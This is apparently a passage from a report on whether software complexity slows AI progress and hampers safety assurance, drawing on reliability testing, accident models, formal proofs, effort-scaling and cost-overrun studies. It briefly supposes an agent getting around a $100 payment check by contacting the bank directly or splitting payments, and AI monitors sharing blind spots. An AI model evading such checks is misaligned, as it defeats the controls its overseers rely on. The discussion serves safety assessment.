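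Gwern's point about approximation applies poorly to written code. A trip that is 0.05% too long is nearly as good as the best one, but a million-line program with errors in 0.05% of its lines has 500 faulty lines, any of which might crash it or corrupt its results. Gwern also points out that proofs of difficulty usually concern the worst case, while ordinary cases are often easy. This doesn't answer the claim that large programs cost disproportionately more, because that claim is about ordinary projects.

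Casado and Nagaraj (2026) present a business version of the view in *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke*, a commentary in *Fortune*. The law, from Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, is that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because the new people need training and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and twenty form 190. Casado and Nagaraj argue that AI companies avoid the problem because small teams can improve a model by spending more on computing power and data.

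Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and the article's main figure comes from the firm's internal data. In that data, larger AI companies earn nearly three times as much revenue per employee as other software and technology companies. But revenue per employee depends on demand and on how much a company spends on computers, so it is weak evidence of how hard the software is to change. A company that keeps its team small also doesn't break Brooks's law, which is about what happens when teams grow.

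This reply assumes that computing power and AI labour will keep growing faster than the extra work complexity creates. One reason Kurzweil gave for expecting computing power to keep growing is that the pressure to replace vacuum tubes increased as they reached their limit. AI labour also seems to be becoming more capable. Willison quotes Karpathy as saying that OpenAI's best coding model can work for an hour and "coherently restructure an entire code base", though this is one expert's impression and not a measurement.

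If AI labour becomes that plentiful, it may weaken the case for the bitter lesson. Patel suggested to Sutton that millions of AI researchers might find it worthwhile to design elaborate, specialised systems by hand, since their numbers would grow along with computing power. Sutton was doubtful, noting that the game-playing program AlphaZero improved on its predecessor by doing without human knowledge. Progress could continue either way, but hand-designed systems would leave far more written software to check.

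## The view that complexity makes safety assurance harder

To make progress, a developer needs only one version of a system that usually works and can discard the others, but a safety assessor has to show that the version people will use almost never fails badly in any of the conditions where they will use it. Suppose a coding agent completes nine tasks in ten but deletes a customer's data in one task in 10,000. A trial of 100 tasks is enough to show the developer that the agent is useful, but there is a 99% chance that the trial will not reveal the deletions.

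Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that engineers could make software extremely reliable and not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. Some complex software has been that reliable. The Bell system's telephone switches in the US were reportedly down for no more than three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990.

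### How long a test has to run

The best possible result of a test is no failures at all, and how much that proves depends on how long the test ran. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, modelled a program that receives a steady stream of inputs, each with the same small probability p of causing a failure. The probability that n inputs in a row cause no failure is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. If K inputs arrive every hour, then n is Kt after t hours, and the failure rate λ is Kp per hour. This gives the exponential distribution:

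P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

An assessor who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below λ needs a test that a worse system would probably fail. More exactly, a system with a rate of λ or higher should have at most a 5% chance of getting through without a failure. The shortest such test satisfies

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λt = ln 20 ≈ 3, and t ≈ 3/λ

The usual requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the software running day and night.

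| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | One copy | 1,000 copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per thousand hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours. To give even odds that the program will survive a billion hours, this observer needs a billion hours of failure-free testing, which is a third of the figure above and just as impractical. An observer who already trusts the program needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from the earlier trust. For example, an observer who concludes after a thousand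 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must have more or less believed that at the start.

The airliner requirement is less extreme than it looks. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it still leaves about a 10% chance of such a failure in just one of the many critical systems on board. AI products can accumulate hours much faster. If a million copies of an agent each worked 2,000 hours a year, one catastrophe per billion hours would mean two a year.

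Most AI products don't need such a strict limit, because most of their mistakes do much less harm than a plane crash. An assessor can also skip the calculation if a model is unable to do the harmful thing. For example, a safety case might claim that a model cannot help with a certain kind of attack. That claim becomes harder to support as models become more capable.

### Ways to shorten the test

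Testing many copies at once can save time. Butler and Finelli thought this would not help much, because the fault-tolerant systems they had in mind were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten. Copies of an AI system are far cheaper. A million of them would complete three billion hours of testing in about four months, so the 340,000-year figure is not a forecast of how long an AI developer would need.

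However, the hours count only if the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a reliability figure describes a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert it to another. A million copies working in the same simulated office would all miss whatever the simulation leaves out. Hostile users also search for inputs that cause failures, so a low failure rate on ordinary inputs does not protect against them.

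Someone also has to decide whether each result was correct, which Butler and Finelli note can take much longer than running the program. A flight computer's output is usually a number that can be checked against a limit. The work of an agent that has spent a day changing a company's software is much harder to judge. A second AI system could do the judging, but its mistakes would limit what the test could show.

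Fixing faults as they appear doesn't remove the need for a long test. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, its estimated mean time to failure rose by a factor of 3.6, but total testing time rose by a factor of almost 12. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. Each fix may also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except another long test. The safety case for a system that changes every few weeks will therefore keep losing some of its evidence.

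Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions give. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. One likely reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Similarly, if one AI model monitors another and both learned from similar data, they may miss the same cases, and multiplying their error rates would make the pair look safer than it is.

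### Accidents in which every part works

Testing a whole system long enough to show that it is safe could take centuries, so engineers usually test its parts and calculate how the whole will behave. Leveson (2004) argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that this method overlooks an increasingly common type of accident, in which the parts do what their designers intended but interact dangerously.

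One such accident happened at a chemical plant in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, and it followed this rule. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only started to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

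No component had failed, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. Leaving the controls alone is usually sensible, but it is dangerous right after someone has added catalyst. To notice the danger, an engineer would have had to consider the gearbox alarm, the chemistry and the timing together.

Leveson concludes that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its parts. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. An assessor must therefore consider how parts interact, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might interact, not counting larger groups or the order of events. Software makes such connections easy to add. Space, weight and strength limit how elaborate a mechanical design can become, but no physical limit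 stops a programmer from writing something that nobody fully understands.

Safety features also add parts to a system. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, the second meant to protect against errors in the first. All the software problems in flight tests came from the code that managed the two versions, not from the control software itself. Agent scaffolds may have a similar problem, since Barbaste and colleagues attributed some of the extra code in the larger products to safety.

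Accidents like these show how an interaction between parts can cause a failure that separate checks miss, but they can't show how often this happens, because investigators study systems that failed. It can also be hard to tell whether every part worked. Leveson classes the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 with the reactor accident, but JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) describes something closer to an ordinary software fault.

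The lander sent back no data during its descent, but the review board had little doubt about the probable cause. When the landing legs unfolded, a sensor probably gave a false signal that the lander had touched down. The software was meant to start checking for touchdown at a height of 40 metres and ignore any earlier signal. The board found that this part of the software was "not properly implemented" and kept the false signal. The software would then have shut off the engines at 40 metres, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres a second instead of 2.4.

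More worryingly for an assessor, a team of more than 50 senior experts had identified a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure before the landing. The contractor then described the software's design and testing to them in a way that left them with no concerns about it. Knowing which interaction to worry about was not enough, because their evidence about the software was wrong.

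### Designing a system so that less needs checking

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and quickly affect one another. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) find this too pessimistic. They object that Perrow considered only redundancy when he argued that safety measures add complexity, and that engineers can also make a system safer by simplifying it.

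Air traffic control is their example. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors and each flight into phases, with strict rules for handing an aircraft from one controller to the next. Each controller therefore deals with only a small part of a very complicated system. Wide gaps between aircraft give controllers time to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous.

The same approach can make the parcel program from earlier far easier to test. Suppose the program is split into five functions, each of which calculates its own surcharge from the details of the parcel, without using the other four, and passes the result to a line that adds them up. Each function has 32 routes, so 160 tests cover all five, plus a check of the addition. If someone later changes one function, 32 tests cover its routes again. Splitting the program does not by itself reduce its 33.5 million routes, and the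 saving disappears if a function starts to depend on the others' results, for example by giving a discount on the running total.

Engineers can also put the most dangerous decisions in a small, separate system and hold the rest to a lower standard. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to add separate safety mechanisms. By the same calculation as before, showing a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure, which is practical for some shutdown systems. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

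For an AI agent, the small separate system might be a check that blocks any payment above $100. An assessor can examine the check without understanding the model, and most of the evidence still holds when the developer replaces the model. This is probably the best answer to the claim that any change invalidates a whole safety case. But the check works only if the agent can't get around it. An agent that can run its own programs might contact the bank directly or split a large payment into many small ones.

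Separation can also make a system less useful. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often build tightly connected systems because they are more efficient and can do more. Much of an agent's value comes from combining a company's email, files, code and payments, but each added tool gives an assessor more combinations to consider.

### Proving that software meets a specification

Testing checks a sample of a program's behaviour, while a mathematical proof can cover all of it. An engineer writes a precise statement, such as "no parcel ever has a negative price", and proves that it follows from the code. One proof covers all 33.5 million routes and every possible weight. In a machine-checked proof, a small, well-studied program verifies each step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

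Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that the set of such problems was "now empty". The best-known sign of progress since then is seL4, an operating system's core program, which controls what other programs can do. Klein and colleagues proved in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that its 8,700 lines of C code match a specification of what the kernel should do. The proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. Of those years, 11 went into the proof of seL4 itself and the rest into reusable tools and methods.

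That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At the same rate, a scaffold of 512,000 lines, the size press analyses gave for Claude Code, would need nearly 12 million lines of proof and about 1,200 person-years of work. This estimate is rough because the two programs use different languages and the effort might not rise in proportion to size. But it explains why developers have rarely tried to prove large products correct.

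AI could change this calculation more than any other development. It is unusually well suited to writing proofs, because a computer can check every attempt and reject the bad ones. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but on only 27% in Lean, where the author must write more of the proof. Most of the tasks involved programs far smaller than an operating system.

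If AI becomes able to do this for much larger programs, the work that made seL4 exceptional may take little human effort, and developers could repeat a proof each time they change the code. That would weaken the assurance argument's premise that rechecking takes more work than developers put into it, at least for the parts of a system where people can state precisely what safety requires.

### What a proof leaves out

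A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes safe behaviour. A proof would have confirmed that the computer in the chemical plant followed its rule to leave the controls alone after an alarm, but that rule was unsafe.

A 1993 aircraft accident in Warsaw shows how reasonable such a rule can look. Leveson (2011) notes in slides about the accident that the software on the Lufthansa Airbus A320 protected against reverse thrust in the air. It treated compression of the landing gear as a sign that the aircraft was down. According to the accident report on the University of Bielefeld's site, the left landing gear touched the runway nine seconds after the right, about 750 metres further on. Until then, the software blocked reverse thrust and the spoilers, the wing panels that help an aircraft slow down. The aircraft ran off the end of the wet runway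 and two people died. A correct proof that reverse thrust stayed locked until the landing gear compressed would not have prevented their deaths.

Proofs also depend on assumptions about everything outside the code. The seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked and that the compiler correctly turned the C code into machine instructions. Littlewood and Strigini saw this gap between a formal description and the real product as a more basic problem than mistakes in proofs, because better proof techniques would not remove it.

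The easiest rules to specify for an AI agent are about its scaffold. A developer might prove that the agent can never run a command outside an approved list. That proof is useful, but an approved command can still delete the wrong file, and which file is wrong depends on what its owner wanted. Nobody has a precise definition of "does nothing the owner would object to". Specifications can improve as people learn from accidents, as they have in aviation, and AI may help find cases that a draft has missed. Someone still has to decide whether the specification covers everything that matters, and a computer can't check that decision the way it checks a proof.

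## Do effort and defects grow faster than software size?

The argument that complexity slows AI progress depends on large programs taking more effort per line than small ones. The argument that complexity makes safety assurance harder depends on a weaker claim, that larger systems contain more faults in total, even if they have no more per line. Data on finished projects support the claim about faults much better than the claim about effort.

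### Published effort exponents

In the formula Effort = a × Size^b, a is the effort for a program of one unit, such as a thousand lines, and b is the effort exponent. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line:

ln(Effort) = ln(a) + b × ln(Size)

A researcher can therefore plot finished projects on logarithmic scales, fit a line through them and read off b as its slope.

Larger projects usually have larger teams, whose members spend more time keeping one another informed, and documentation can grow faster than code. Both would push b above 1. But some work, such as setting up tools, takes nearly the same effort in a project of any size. Larger projects therefore need less of this effort per line, which would push b below 1. *Explaining the Cost of European Space and Military Projects* (Briand, El Emam and Wieczorek, 1998) gives reasons of both kinds.

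Most practitioners seem to expect b to be above 1. In *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*, Jørgensen and Kitchenham informally reviewed project-planning advice on the internet. Several writers believed that large projects take more effort per line, and none believed the opposite. One of these writers, Steve McConnell, argues that programmers write code at about the same rate in projects of any size, but that other activities take up a larger share of the effort in larger projects.

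COCOMO, a well-known family of formulas for estimating software costs, reflects the same expectation. The paper on its second version, *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, presents the exponent as a way of modelling diseconomies of scale, meaning costs per line that rise with size. In its manual for COCOMO II, the USC Center for Software Engineering (2000) gives the formula as

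Person-months = 2.94 × (thousands of lines)^E × adjustments

where E plays the part of b. Leaving the adjustments out, a program of 100,000 lines takes 294 person-months if E is 1 and about 740 if E is 1.2. Users calculate E from five ratings of their project, and it can come out below 1.

Published measurements vary too much to confirm the practitioners' view. Jørgensen and Kitchenham cite a survey of twelve studies whose exponents ranged from 0.66 to 1.49. At the lowest value, a program ten times larger takes 4.6 times the effort, and at the highest it takes 31 times. Eight of the twelve studies found an exponent below 1.

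Other results are also mixed. Walston and Felix found an exponent of 0.91 for IBM projects, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *COCOMO* page. Briand and colleagues found economies of scale in 64 European space and military projects. They also report that Kitchenham had earlier analyzed twelve data sets and could not distinguish most of the exponents from 1. *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in Software Development* (Comstock, Jiang and Davies, 2011) says that researchers have reached no consensus.

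Briand and colleagues also found that larger teams were substantially less productive. So Brooks could be right that coordination takes a lot of effort, even if large projects in the same data took less effort per line.

### Why regression cannot settle the exponent

Jørgensen and Kitchenham argue that regression, the usual method, cannot show whether b is above or below 1, so they do not conclude from the low exponents that large projects need less effort per unit of size.

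Regression fits a line by minimising the errors in the predicted variable and treating the other variable as exact, so predicting effort from software size gives a different line from predicting size from effort. The Shape of Code blog post *Uncertainty in data causes inconsistent models to be fitted* fits both lines to the same projects, and one shows economies of scale while the other shows diseconomies.

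The size of the disagreement follows from the formulas for the two slopes. Let r be the correlation between ln(Effort) and ln(Size), and let s_E and s_S be their standard deviations. Then

slope for predicting effort from size: b₁ = r × s_E / s_S

slope for predicting size from effort: b₂ = r × s_S / s_E

and multiplying them gives b₁ × b₂ = r². If the points lay exactly on a line, r² would be 1 and the two slopes would agree, since b₂ would equal 1/b₁. Now suppose that r is 0.8 and the standard deviations are equal, which is fairly typical of software data. Then r² is 0.64 and both slopes are 0.8. By the first regression, effort grows as Size^0.8, so a program ten times larger takes 6.3 times the effort. By the second, size grows as Effort^0.8, which means that effort grows as Size^1.25 and the same program takes 18 times the effort.

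Jørgensen and Kitchenham also simulated 3,000 projects in which effort was exactly proportional to size, so the true exponent was 1. After they added random measurement errors of about 10% to both variables, predicting effort from size gave an exponent of 0.8. When they removed the quarter of projects with the least effort, the exponent fell to 0.55. Real data sets often leave out low-effort projects too. One that they examined excluded any job that took less than 200 hours.

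In ten real data sets, predicting effort from size never showed a significant diseconomy of scale, and predicting size from effort never showed a significant economy of scale. Researchers normally predict effort from size, so the eight exponents less than 1 may reflect that choice more than a real economy of scale in software.

The simulation probably exaggerates the effect of measurement error, because its largest project was only twice the size of its smallest. Jørgensen and Kitchenham acknowledge that a wider range of sizes reduces the bias. If ln(Size) had a standard deviation of 1, so that many projects were several times larger than others, errors of 10% would lower the exponent by only about 1%. But real errors may be larger than 10%. In one study, pairs of people measuring the same software differed by a median of 12%, and another set of measurements varied by 28%.

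A wider range of project sizes doesn't correct for variables that researchers leave out. In one data set, controlling for project duration lowered the exponent from 0.94 to 0.71. Controlling for developers' skill or the quality of their tools might raise or lower it. The data probably also omit cancelled projects, since a project abandoned because it became too complex never reaches a final size. If such projects are mostly large, the remaining data understate the effort that large projects require.

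Jørgensen and Kitchenham recommend controlled experiments and close comparisons of how small and large projects spend their time. They could not find a good study of a question as basic as whether management takes a growing share of the effort as projects grow. The second premise of the progress argument is therefore unproven, but these studies don't refute it. The evidence is compatible with an exponent somewhat above or somewhat below 1.

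### Changing a program that already exists

AI developers often extend software they already have, and the effort this takes depends heavily on how much of the program a change affects. COCOMO first applied the exponent to the size of the whole product. This overestimated the effort for a product of 10 million lines, because the changes left most of the code unchanged.

COCOMO II applies the exponent only to the code that programmers add or modify, and increases that amount to allow for the work of understanding the program. For a programmer who has never seen the program, the increase is 10% for clear, well-structured code and 50% for badly tangled code. There is no increase for a programmer who works with the program every day.

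The manual also estimates how many connections between modules someone has to recheck after a change. If all m modules of a program connect to one another and a change modifies k of them, the number is

k × (m − k) + k × (k − 1) / 2

Modifying 2 modules out of 10 means rechecking 17 of the 45 connections, so a change to 20% of the modules affects 38% of the connections. Modifying 2 modules out of 100 means rechecking 197 of 4,950 connections, which is a much smaller share but more than eleven times as many connections.

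Few programs are that densely connected, and good design can limit the number of connections, as it does in air traffic control. If each module connects to only five others, changing two of them affects at most ten connections, whether the program has 100 modules or 10,000. Two programs of the same length can therefore take very different amounts of effort to change, which may be one reason the measured exponents vary.

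### Faults in large and small modules

Most research on software faults compares modules within a program rather than whole programs. A module may be a function, a file or a class (a bundle of related functions and data). The usual measure is defect density, the number of known faults per thousand lines of code.

In 1984, Basili and Perricone reported that, to their surprise, the shortest modules in a 90,000-line Fortran program had the most faults per thousand lines. Shape of Code's *Optimal function length* reproduces their figures.

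| Module length in lines | All modules | Only modules with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 16.0 | 65.0 |
| 51–100 | 12.6 | 33.3 |
| 101–150 | 12.4 | 24.6 |
| 151–200 | 7.6 | 13.4 |
| Over 200 | 6.4 | 9.7 |

The software researcher Hatton proposed an ideal module length of 200 to 400 lines in any programming language. Hatton argued that a module of this length just fills a programmer's short-term memory. A longer module would overflow it and be harder to understand, while a very short one would use it inefficiently. A forum post, *Software errors and working memory*, quotes Hatton's advice to write 1,000 lines as five modules of 200 lines instead of fifty modules of 20.

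This contradicts the common advice to break programs into small pieces. A student quoted in the slides for Malaiya (2000), *Module Size Distribution and Defect Density*, "almost caused a riot at work" by mentioning the data.

Malaiya offers a formula that would explain Hatton's pattern. For a module of s lines,

Defect density = a/s + b + c × s

The first term represents faults that come with every module, however short, such as a misunderstanding about the data that one module passes to another. The second represents ordinary mistakes, which are equally likely on any line, and the third represents mistakes about how lines in the same module affect each other. (The a and b here are unrelated to those in the effort formula.) In Malaiya's example, a is 120, b is 1.8 and c is 0.006. Fifty modules of 20 lines would then contain about 7.9 faults in total, five modules of 200 lines would contain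 3.6, and one module of 1,000 lines would contain about 7.9.

The evidence for the rising part of the curve is weak. Malaiya's own fit to Basili and Perricone's data sets c to zero, so defect density never rises. Shape of Code reanalysed the studies cited for an optimal length, and most showed density falling as modules got longer. *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* (El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 2000) looked in three systems for a length beyond which classes suddenly become more fault-prone, and found none.

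### The trouble with dividing by size

El Emam and colleagues also dispute the falling part of the curve. A chart of defect density against size has size on both axes, because density is faults divided by size. If every module had exactly two faults, a 20-line module would have a density of 100 faults per thousand lines and a 2,000-line module would have a density of 1. The chart would slope steeply downward even though size had no effect on the number of faults. They cite a simulation by Rosenberg in which density and size were always negatively correlated.

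To show how misleading this can be, they divided lung cancer death rates by the number of packs people smoked a day. The resulting chart makes three-quarters of a pack a day look safest. The same mistake can make large modules look quick to write. *Plotting artifacts when the axis involves lines of code* (Shape of Code, 2019) describes a chart in which lines written per hour seemed to rise with module length. The author then noticed that the number of lines was on both axes.

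Malaiya replies that Rosenberg's argument assumes that the number of faults doesn't depend on size, and that if this were true, larger modules would have a lower fault density. This is a fair point, since in the example with two faults per module, the longer module does have fewer faults per line. Faults per line is the right measure for a team that has to write 1,000 lines, because the team can only choose how to divide them into modules. A smoker would be wrong to consider only the risk per pack, because smoking more packs adds to the total risk.

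Leaving out modules without faults does create a false decline in fault density as modules get longer. A 20-line module with a single fault has a density of 50 faults per thousand lines, so short modules will always have high densities if researchers count only faulty ones. In Basili and Perricone's data, the shortest group of modules has almost seven times the density of the longest when only faulty modules are counted, but only 2.5 times when all modules are. Withrow's 1990 study of Ada software, which put the best module length at about 225 lines, left out the 62% of modules that had no faults.

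Koru and colleagues avoided these problems in a 2008 study of ten programs from KOffice, an open-source office suite. They followed each class through almost eight years of changes, recording its length at each change and whether the next one fixed a fault. They then used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how patients' characteristics affect their risk of dying. Syer, Nagappan and colleagues (2014) note that this approach has an advantage over ordinary models, which predict whether a module will have a fault but not when.

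The rate of fixes was roughly proportional to Size^β, with β between 0.41 and 0.84 in the ten programs. A class ten times longer therefore needed between 2.6 and 7 times as many fixes, which is fewer per line. In nine of the programs, β was below 1 with 95% confidence. Koru and colleagues also calculated that, in an IBM database system, reviewers with time to read 40,000 lines would cover 4.4 times as many faults by starting with the shortest classes as with the longest.

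This is better evidence than the density charts, but it may still understate how fast faults increase with size. A change that repairs three faults in a long class counts as one fix. Koru and colleagues also compared classes only with others that had a similar number of earlier fixes, which could hide part of the effect of size.

People also find faults only in code that runs. *Impact of function size on number of reported faults* (Shape of Code, 2020) points out that short functions contain fewer branches, so their lines run more often and any mistakes are more likely to show up. If 30 lines of a 100-line function rarely run, few people will report the faults in them. This would be a problem for a safety assessor, because an unusual input could still trigger those faults.

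Code length also seems to account for much of what more elaborate measures of complexity predict. Never Work in Theory's *The confounding effect of class size on the validity of object-oriented metrics* (2011) describes how El Emam and colleagues repeated some experiments that had linked such measures to faults. The measures no longer predicted faults once the researchers took the number of lines into account. This suggests that counting dependencies class by class adds little to counting lines, though it doesn't show that dependencies are harmless.

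### From modules to whole systems

Large systems can have many faults even when their long modules have a low defect density. Suppose β is 0.6 and a program has 100 classes of 100 lines each. If the program grows tenfold by adding 900 similar classes, it will have about ten times as many faults. If the existing classes each become ten times longer instead, the number of faults will still quadruple, even though density falls by 60%.

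Comparisons between programs are less reliable than comparisons within one. KFilter, the largest KOffice program, had about 132,000 lines and 1,142 recorded fixes. Krita, a painting program, had about 48,000 lines but 2,961 fixes. Krita's classes also changed far more often, and more changes create more chances to introduce faults and to fix them. An assessor therefore can't apply one product's fault rate to another just because they are similar in size.

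Studies of individual modules also can't show whether faults that involve several modules become more common as a whole system grows. Shape of Code cites a study by Moller and Paulish of a 750,000-line product, in which fixing 15% to 23% of faults, depending on the version, required changes to at least two modules. These faults are probably closer than single-module faults to the dangerous interactions that Leveson described.

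For assurance, the total number of faults usually matters more than the density. NASA's engineers associated a rate of one fault per 10,000 lines with an exceptionally good process. At that rate, a scaffold of 1.1 million lines, the size of OpenAI's Codex, would contain about 110 faults, and at half that rate it would contain 55. A scaffold of 100 lines would probably contain none. Most of the faults in the larger scaffold might be harmless, but an assessor can't know that without finding them. Larger software can therefore be harder to assure even if effort grows more slowly than size and defect density falls.

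### What the exponent would cost an AI developer

Suppose an AI developer's code grows by 21% a year. The effort formula implies that the average effort per line is proportional to Size^(b − 1), so it is multiplied by 1.21^(b − 1) each year. The effort needed to add one more line grows at the same rate.

| Exponent b | Yearly change in cost per line | Change after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 (lowest published) | −6% | −48% |
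| 0.8 | −4% | −32% |
| 1 | none | none |
| 1.2 | +4% | +46% |
| 1.49 (highest published) | +10% | +154% |

The developer would also be writing more lines each year, so its total effort would have to grow by 21% a year if b is 1 and by 26% if b is 1.2.

AI developers' resources appear to be growing much faster than this. The 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI would offset about 14 years of rising effort per line if b is 1.2, and almost six years if b is 1.49. This comparison is rough and probably makes the progress argument look stronger than it is, because the rising effort would affect only the software part of AI research, while the speedup applies to all of it.

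The figures of 4% and 10% are uncertain. They may be too high because they apply the exponent to a whole codebase, which led COCOMO to overestimate the cost of changing large products. They could also be too low for a developer whose code has become badly tangled. The exponents describe differences between finished projects, and costs within one project need not rise smoothly. A team might extend a program for years at a steady cost and then find that it can't add an important feature without rewriting half the program.

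Lines of code are also a poor measure of AI capability, as Mini-SWE-Agent's short scaffold suggests. Coding tools that write needlessly long programs would reduce the effort per line even if each new feature took as much effort as before. None of the effort studies measured the engineering effort behind each gain in capability, which would be more useful for the progress argument.

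## How far do software projects overrun, and what follows for AI forecasts?

Effort exponents describe what finished software cost, but not what its developers expected it to cost. The usual measure of the gap between the two is the cost overrun ratio, a project's actual cost divided by its estimated cost. A ratio of 3 means the project cost three times its estimate, an overrun of 200%. Software has a reputation for enormous overruns, but that reputation alone does not show that forecasts of AI progress are too optimistic.

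### The 189% figure

Much of that reputation goes back to the Standish Group's *CHAOS* (1995), a consultancy report based on a 1994 survey of 365 IT executives. It reported that only 16.2% of software projects finished on time and on budget, that companies cancelled 31.1%, and that the remaining 52.7% would cost 189% of their original estimates. Governments, researchers and consultants then repeated the 189% figure for years, often as an average overrun.

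A project that costs 189% of its estimate costs 1.89 times the estimate, while one that overruns by 189% costs 2.89 times as much as estimated. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken found both versions in Standish's publications, along with a third that included cancelled projects. Of the 50 web documents they examined that cited the figure, half used the higher reading and half the lower.

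The report's own table of overruns supports the lower figure. Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from it and got close to 89%. For the average to be 189%, the 4.4% of responses in the top group, "over 400%", would have to average roughly 2,600%. The report's text also says that almost a third of projects had overruns of 150 to 200%, but the table puts only 10.2% between 101% and 200%. It puts 29.6% between 51% and 100%, which is the same as costing about 150 to 200% of the estimate. So the text probably used "overrun" to mean the whole cost. In *Extreme CHAOS* (2001), The Standish Group itself described the 1994 result as 189% over the estimate.

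Even 89% looks too high. Three peer-reviewed surveys from 1984 to 1992 found average overruns of 33% or 34%. Standish's average excluded successful projects, which those surveys included, but Standish counted too few successes for this to explain the difference. The sample is a more likely explanation, since Standish later wrote that it had asked executives to "share failure stories". When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked Standish how it chose projects, it answered that telling them would be like giving away its business. Standish's later surveys reported average overruns of 142%, 69%, 45% and 43%. It is hard to believe that estimating improved enough in only two years to explain the fall from 142% to 69%.

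The figure also did some harm. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a project that cost about two and a half times its estimate, and a report that excused the project because its overrun was below the industry average.

Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, criticized Standish's figures for problems that a better sample would not fix. Standish counted a project as a success only if it met its estimates, so the result depends on how people estimate as well as on how they work. A company that doubles every estimate will finish nearly everything within budget. A company whose estimates are slightly too high half the time and slightly too low the other half will seem to fail on half its projects, though its forecasts are much more useful. Managers who use this measure to guide their decisions have a reason to pad their estimates. Averaging across companies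 mixes padded estimates with honest and optimistic ones. Eveleens and Verhoef applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts of 1,211 real projects, and the results did not reflect how those projects had gone.

### What 4,677 projects cost

Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, used better data, from 1,471 projects, and found a smaller average cost overrun of 27%. The distribution is more worrying, because one project in six overran by 200% on average. If both figures are right, the other projects came in about 8% under budget on average.

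The largest study, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), covers 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 and cost $56.5 billion in total. About half came from US government agencies, through freedom of information requests, and the rest from companies. The study has both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of the projects.

The median ratio of actual cost to budget was 1.0, so overruns were about as common as underruns. The mean was 1.8. The most extreme project was a small piece of workflow software budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000, a ratio of about 280. Overruns did not get better or worse over the 13 years.

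Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached took part, though some were consultancies that provided projects from many clients. Firms that keep careful records and are willing to share them probably manage projects better than most. The data also exclude cancelled projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect both gaps to make the results look too good, and they are probably right. But a cost ratio would be a poor way to describe a cancelled project. If a company abandons a system after spending half its budget, the ratio is 0.5 even though the company got nothing for the money.

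### Working out the tail

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that large overruns follow a power law, in which the chance of a result falls by a fixed proportion each time its size doubles. Above a ratio of 2, the probability density that fitted best was

p(x) = 0.65 × (x / 2)^−2.3

where x is the cost overrun ratio. Adding up the density beyond a given ratio gives the chance that a project exceeds it, provided that the project has at least doubled its budget:

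P(ratio > x, given ratio > 2) = (x / 2)^−1.3

Summing a power of x raises the power by one, here from −2.3 to −1.3. For a ratio of 10, the chance is 5^−1.3, or about 12%.

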